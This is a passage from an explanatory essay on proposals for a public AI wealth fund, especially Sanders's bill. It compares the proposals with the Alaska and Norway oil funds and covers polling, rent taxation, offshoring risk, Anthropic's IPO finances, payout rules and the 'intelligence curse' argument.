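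Each child owns the money in the account, so the government gets no votes in the companies. This approach takes very little from Alaska beyond the idea that ordinary people should own investments. It has no common fund, and donors choose whom to help. Adults who lose their jobs to AI would get nothing for themselves.

### What the polls asked

The polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults from June 18 to 29 and asked whether they supported legislation that would make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 69% said yes, including 82% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans. A second, randomly chosen group saw a version that named Sanders as the sponsor. In that group, 64% said yes, including 48% of Republicans.

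The question did not mention that government appointees would vote the shares, or that existing shareholders would receive nothing for them. The phrase "owned by the American public" probably also raised support. Napolitan News Service's *Just 23% Say It Is Appropriate for Government To Take Significant Ownership* (August 2025) found much less support for the federal government taking a significant ownership stake in a private company. The two results are compatible, because the second question was not about AI and promised people no share of the money. Many Americans may want part of the profits without wanting the government to run the companies.

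An earlier Verasight poll, from June 3 to 8, let 1,000 adults choose as many policies as they liked from a list of seven. The most popular was to tax AI companies and data centres and pay the revenue to all Americans as a dividend, but only 39.9% chose it, just ahead of free retraining at 37.3% (Verasight, *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*, 2026). People may choose fewer policies from a list than they would approve if asked about each separately, but the result suggests that support for an AI dividend is less solid than the 69% implies.

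### Should the government have a vote?

David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, argues that public ownership would speed up a merger of corporate and government power. He fears that officials could use AI to watch Americans, rewrite history and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. In *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, Ma (2026) also quotes Sacks blaming AI executives for making the proposal appealing by frightening people with predictions of mass job losses.

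Sanders replies that a handful of executives already make these decisions without any say from the public. Commissioners would be accountable and could stop a company from doing something likely to cause widespread job losses. Sanders wants to go further than Altman so that the public has "the ability to stand up and say no". The rules on appointments would make it harder, but not impossible, for a president to fill the commission with loyalists, since one party could still hold four of the seven seats.

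A fund that held only non-voting shares would meet much of Sacks's objection. But Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* argues that public ownership ties the public interest to AI companies' profits and gives the government a reason to remove regulations. Even a 5% non-voting stake could have this effect. If a regulator delayed a risky model, the fund might lose money, and so might every voter who expected a dividend.

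Sanders's bill tries to address this by requiring commissioners to promote public safety and worker welfare as well as the fund's solvency. The published summary does not say that safety comes first. The bill also forbids using the fund to bail out AI companies. Kimball (2026) warns in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that the government would have an incentive to keep them from ever failing. Congress could still rescue them with other money, and would face strong pressure to do so if millions of people were receiving payments.

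Some critics would tax the companies instead of taking shares in them. The government would then get revenue without shareholder votes, and could regulate AI separately. In Verasight's late-June survey, 81% said the government should be able to block the release of an AI system that posed a risk, a power that does not require owning shares. A tax on profits would not entirely remove the conflict of interest, because the Treasury would also collect more when AI companies did well.

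Supporters of public stakes think the critics miss part of the benefit. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that such deals can bring "civic dividends" as well as money. Shares in the chipmaker Intel, in which the government holds a 9.9% stake, had risen by nearly 400% in less than a year by July, although other chipmakers' shares had risen too.

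### After the midterm elections

No plan for a national AI fund had become law by early December 2026, and no AI company appears to have given shares for one. The White House had published no details of its own plan as of July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). Voluntary giving is further along, since donors can already contribute to Trump Accounts.

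When Sanders introduced the bill, Roll Call judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. Sanders's bill will lapse when the current Congress ends and would have to be reintroduced in the next. If it passed, companies or their shareholders could challenge it in court as unconstitutional.

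Altman's plan might face less resistance from the White House, because Trump has spoken warmly of public stakes and the companies would give their shares voluntarily. But it would probably need an act of Congress too, and it depends on rival companies agreeing to give up the same percentage.

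## How AI profits differ from oil revenue

### Who owns the resource?

Alaska owned the land at Prudhoe Bay and Norway controlled the oil under its seabed, so companies had to accept the state's terms before they could drill. AI companies are private, and their investors bought shares without agreeing to such terms. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that Tad DeHaven, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, sees Sanders's plan as a departure from both funds for this reason.

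Sanders answers that AI is "a public resource" too, because its value comes from the books, songs, computer code and conversations that companies used to train it. Andrew Leahey, a tax lawyer, compares this material to oil deposits. He argues that society has a stronger claim on AI models than on ordinary software, because Microsoft wrote Windows without the collected works of Stephen King.

The material used to train AI differs from oil in several ways. Training a model on a novel doesn't use it up, whereas burning a barrel of oil leaves less for future generations. Much of the material also belongs to particular people, and if companies stole it, as Sanders alleges in his bill, they owe compensation to those people, not an equal payment to everyone. Material that is open to all gives no company an advantage over its rivals, so competition should pass much of its value on to customers. *Public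 Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) lists datasets among possible sources of rent, but only unique ones that nobody can replicate.

Leahey would tax each model by its number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts, much as Alaska taxes each barrel of oil. But engineers can train a large or a small model on the same data, so the number of parameters is a poor measure of how much human knowledge went in. Leahey also overestimates the revenue, because a tax of a millionth of a penny per parameter would raise $10,000 from a trillion parameters, not tens of millions of dollars.

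A better case for a public share is that a few companies may earn far more from AI than they needed to justify their investment. Governments could tax those profits regardless of who owned the data, since they already tax profits from many things they never owned. They would have to find a way to do so without driving away the companies or the investment.

### Taxing rent without taxing risk

Economists like taxes on rent, the return above what a company needs to justify an investment, because the company will still invest after paying them. Korinek and Lockwood would tax rents heavily but, for now, leave mostly untaxed the normal return on capital, without which investors wouldn't build data centres.

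Rent can look like a reward for risk. Suppose ten start-ups each raise $10 billion. Nine fail, and the tenth is eventually worth $120 billion. The winner's gain of $110 billion looks like an enormous rent, but the investors as a group have made only $20 billion on $100 billion. A 50% tax on the winner's gain would take $55 billion and leave them with $65 billion, which is $35 billion less than they invested.

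Norway reduces this problem by letting oil companies deduct their investments immediately. If a government did the same for all ten start-ups and paid the failed ones their share in cash, it would cover half of the original $100 billion and later take half of the $120 billion. The investors would put in $50 billion and get back $60 billion, the same 20% return as without the tax. Korinek and Lockwood consider this the right tax in theory but hard to run, because the government has to treat losses as generously as gains.

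Sanders's tax on shares gives no refunds for companies that fail. Korinek and Lockwood write that a surprise levy on existing wealth does little damage in theory, because the investments have already been made. They still consider it impractical, partly because a government that has imposed one such levy cannot easily promise not to impose another.

Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would require a company, after its first payment, to give the fund one new share for every share it issued to investors or employees. A project paid for with new shares would therefore have to be worth about twice its cost before the existing private shareholders gained anything. Companies could avoid this by borrowing or by spending their own profits, but young AI companies have little profit to spend.

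### Can AI companies leave?

Norway's oil fields stay in Norway even if oil companies leave, but an AI company can move its headquarters, record its profits in a low-tax country or run its models in foreign data centres. The Center Square, a news service, reported warnings that Sanders's bill would push companies offshore.

The bill's rule against companies moving abroad is based on a company's shareholders and managers, but it has gaps. The test of where the managers are applies only if at least a quarter of the company's staff, pay, assets or income is also in the United States. The rule exempts companies that do substantial business in their new home country, and it does not stop researchers from leaving to found a new company abroad. The tax applies to any corporation with enough AI revenue, but the US government would struggle to make a Chinese company issue shares to it.

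Leaving the United States would still be costly for AI companies, because data centres take years to build and need a great deal of electricity, and many of the best customers and engineers are there. Shares have an advantage over a yearly profits tax, because a shareholder in the parent company has a claim on its profits wherever its accountants record them. This supports taxes paid in shares. According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the legal scholars Bearer-Friend and Polcz favour such taxes for generative AI firms.

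A tax on consumer spending would be harder to escape. Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to become the main source of revenue if AI replaces much human labour. A permanent 25% tax on spending cuts what people's money can buy by a fifth, whether the money came from wages, shares or an inheritance. A foreign AI company would owe the tax on sales to American households, just as an American company would. But ordinary households would pay it too, so it would narrow the gap between rich and poor only if the government distributed the revenue fairly evenly.

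### Keeping all the shares in one industry

Alaska and Norway exchanged oil, a single asset with a volatile price, for investments in thousands of companies. A fund that kept its AI shares would still depend on one industry, and nobody yet knows how profitable that industry will be.

Anthropic published detailed accounts before it listed on the stock market in November 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, 12 times that of a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). But it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing. Excluding share-based pay and some charitable charges, its margin was 15%. It has committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Its net loss for the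 first nine months of the year was $104 billion, of which $94 billion was an accounting charge, according to *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (Associated Press, 2026).

Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reported that the offering still valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that the shares opened 34% higher the next day, briefly taking the company's value above $2 trillion. A fund that owned half of the company would have gained more than $250 billion in a morning, and could lose as much just as quickly.

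OpenAI expected a loss for 2026, although *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026) describes the company's revenue as accelerating. The largest technology companies make most of their profits from selling things other than AI, as the British magazine Prospect points out. The chipmaker Nvidia does profit from AI, partly by selling chips to companies in which it has invested. If those companies ran into trouble, a fund that owned shares in them and in Nvidia would lose money on both.

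A 5% payout would be difficult to sustain from companies like these. Five percent of Anthropic's value at the offering price is $75 billion, more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, argues that technology companies pay such small dividends that the fund would have to sell shares and so lose votes. The bill bars any payout that would require a sale, but it doesn't clearly forbid the commission from choosing to sell. If the commission gradually sold shares and bought other investments, it would be doing what Alaska and Norway did with their oil, but it would give up the control that Sanders wants.

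Korinek and Lockwood's argument that AI shares work as insurance is the best reason to hold them despite the risk. If AI stalls, the shares will earn little, but most people will still have jobs and pay income tax. If AI replaces workers, tax revenue from wages will fall just as the shares become valuable. I find this a persuasive argument for owning some AI shares, but the insurance could fail if AI replaced many workers while competition between AI companies kept their profits low. The gains would then go to the businesses that use AI and to their customers, so a fund would need shares in those businesses as well.

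### When the regulator owns shares

DeHaven also objects that the US government, which already buys from AI companies, taxes them and investigates them, could not stay neutral if it also owned part of them. Norway has faced this problem with oil. It promotes clean energy at home but still issues licences to drill in the Arctic, and its stated policy is to "not dismantle but develop" the industry, Prospect notes. This is partly because the industry employs many Norwegians, but the state would also lose a lot of revenue if fields closed early.

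Norway's oil fund itself creates less of a conflict of interest, because it invests only abroad and cannot own more than 10% of the voting shares in most listed companies. An American AI fund would instead hold large stakes in companies that its own government regulates.

Sanders's bill tries to make the fund a stricter owner by letting its representatives on company boards put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit, and by barring shareholders from suing them for it. The American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, objects that government directors would slow innovation and deprive customers of new products. Sanders considers the power to slow AI down one of the bill's purposes.

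### What spending rule would suit AI?

When a state sells a barrel of oil, it has one less in the ground. Spending the money now uses up an asset that future residents could have shared, so it makes sense to save it. AI profits don't use up anything comparable. If they keep growing, future generations will be richer than people today, which is a reason to spend more now. If rivals compete them away, the windfall will have been temporary, and a government should save it as it would oil money. In a sign that competition has already begun, discounts and price cuts on new models cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters.

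Korinek and Lockwood study a closely related problem, which is how much people should take each year from a stock of AI capital that would otherwise keep growing. In their simplest model the answer is about 4% however fast the capital grows. In a more general version, growth matters:

share taken = 1 − β^σ × G^(σ−1)

Here β is the weight people give to next year's consumption compared with this year's, σ is their willingness to move consumption between years, and G is the factor by which the capital grows in a year if nobody takes any of it. With β at 0.96, σ at 0.5 and growth of 20% a year (G = 1.2), people should take about 11% of the capital. With no growth (G = 1), they should take 2%.

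A payout that suits a boom would therefore quickly drain a fund whose companies had stopped growing. Since nobody knows which case applies, it seems safer to start with a low rate and raise it later, because a payment people have come to expect is hard to cut, as Alaska's yearly arguments over the dividend show.

The averaging period also affects how quickly payments fall. Sanders's bill sets the payout at 5% of the fund's average month-end value over a single fiscal year, so Congress would not know the exact figure until the year had ended. If AI shares fell by half and stayed there, payments would halve within about two years. Under Alaska's five-year average, the draw would shrink by about a tenth of its original size each year for five years.

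### How much per person?

Alaska's $91.9 billion fund is worth about $124,000 per resident. Norway's is worth more than $390,000 per citizen, according to Prospect. The United States has about 342 million people, so even a very large sum would be small per person.

| Fund | Total value | Value per American | Yearly payment at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $125 | $6 |
| 5% of Anthropic, at its offering price | $75 billion | $219 | $11 |
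| 5% of every company in Sanders's estimate | $700 billion | $2,050 | $102 |
| Sanders's fund | $7 trillion | $20,500 | $1,020 |
| A fund as large per person as Alaska's | $42 trillion | $124,000 | $6,200 |
| A fund as large per person as Norway's | $133 trillion | $390,000 | $19,500 |

Columbia Gorge News puts the payment from Sanders's fund at $1,045, using a slightly smaller population. Either way, the payment is close to Alaska's 2025 dividend and far too little to live on. Paying every American $1,000 a month would cost $4.1 trillion a year. At a 5% payout, that would require an $82 trillion fund, almost six times the combined value of all the companies Sanders wants to tax.

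The $7 trillion estimate may be too high. Cameron argues that the companies would lose value once the government took half of each one to slow them down. R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* adds that Sanders has proposed halting data centre construction, which would hold back the growth the estimate assumes.

According to Prospect, American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, so the $350 billion a year from Sanders's fund would replace about 3% of their pay. The magazine concludes that the cost of replacing lost incomes would quickly exceed the wealth from an AI boom.

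That conclusion may be too pessimistic. If AI took over work worth trillions of dollars, the money employers saved on wages would be split among AI companies, the businesses that use AI and, through lower prices, customers. The economy could afford much larger payments than today's share prices suggest. But a fund that owned only AI companies would collect just part of the gains, so the government would probably need broader taxes as well.

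### Would governments still need their citizens?

Countries with a lot of oil have often done badly, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, summarise research linking oil to autocracy, weak institutions, civil conflict and slow growth. One explanation is that a government with oil money doesn't need to tax its people, so it has less reason to educate or listen to them.

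*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AI could weaken governments' financial reason to invest in their citizens, as oil revenue can, but on a much larger scale. Governments now gain from healthy, educated citizens because those citizens work and pay tax. If AI did the work, governments would live on taxes from AI companies, and schools or unemployment benefits would bring them no financial return. Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger than oil's because an oil state still needs people as officials and soldiers, and it has a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. AI could replace the officials and soldiers too, and it won't run out.

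Oil money does not always have this result. *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?* (Torvik, 2009) finds that resource-rich countries grow more slowly on average, but contrasts Nigeria and Venezuela with the more successful Norway and Botswana. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per person. By 2010, Oman had cut child deaths from 159 per 1,000 births to 9, while Equatorial Guinea still had an infant death rate of 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on welfare when they fear revolt. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and armed drones could remove that fear.

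Norway is their main example of a country that escaped through good government. It was already a stable democracy with honest officials and an active press when it found oil, and they doubt that many countries could copy it. *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway* (Listhaug, 2005) describes how the state also took an active part in oil production and taxed it heavily, which put the money under political control from early on.

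But Norway doesn't really test the intelligence curse. Its fund covers only about a quarter of central government spending, so the state still depends on people who work and pay tax. Norway's record shows that a strong democracy can manage a large resource rent while its citizens keep their economic importance, which Drago and Laine fear people will lose.

Alaska is in some ways a closer test, because it has no personal income tax and relies heavily on its fund. Its politicians still answer to voters and pay for schools, but they have cut the dividend well below the formula in state law. Alaskans still work and have federal rights as American citizens, so their situation is far from a world without jobs. Even so, Alaska's experience suggests that a legal formula is weak protection for people who have come to rely on a payment, and that their votes protect them more.

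Drago and Laine also warn that a country that taxed AI to pay for a basic income could fall behind countries that didn't. Norway's high oil tax offers little reassurance, because nobody can move a Norwegian oil field to a country with lower taxes.

### Sharing across borders

Both oil funds benefit only their own people. Few foreigners had reason to object, because Alaska's oil did not put workers in countries such as India out of a job. American AI, however, could replace call-centre staff and programmers in countries that would receive nothing from an American fund.

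The public-resource argument makes this harder to justify. Sanders's bill declares that AI draws on "the collective knowledge of humanity" and that its wealth "must benefit humanity", but its payments would go only to people in the United States, about 4% of humanity. If everyone who contributed to the training data had an equal claim, the fund's $350 billion a year would come to about $42 per person worldwide. That would mean little to most Americans but much more to the world's poorest people.

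The Windfall Clause is the main proposal for sharing AI profits with the whole world. In its example, a firm gives away $488 billion in 2060, or roughly $50 for each of the 10 billion people who may be alive by then. But national governments have little reason to make companies sign it, since foreigners don't vote in their elections.

Other countries can tax what their residents spend on AI services, even if the company is American. They can also buy shares, as Norway has done, and collect part of the profits without help from the US government. But Norway had decades of oil money to invest. A poor country whose workers lose their jobs to foreign AI may have few savings to buy shares with and little AI spending to tax.
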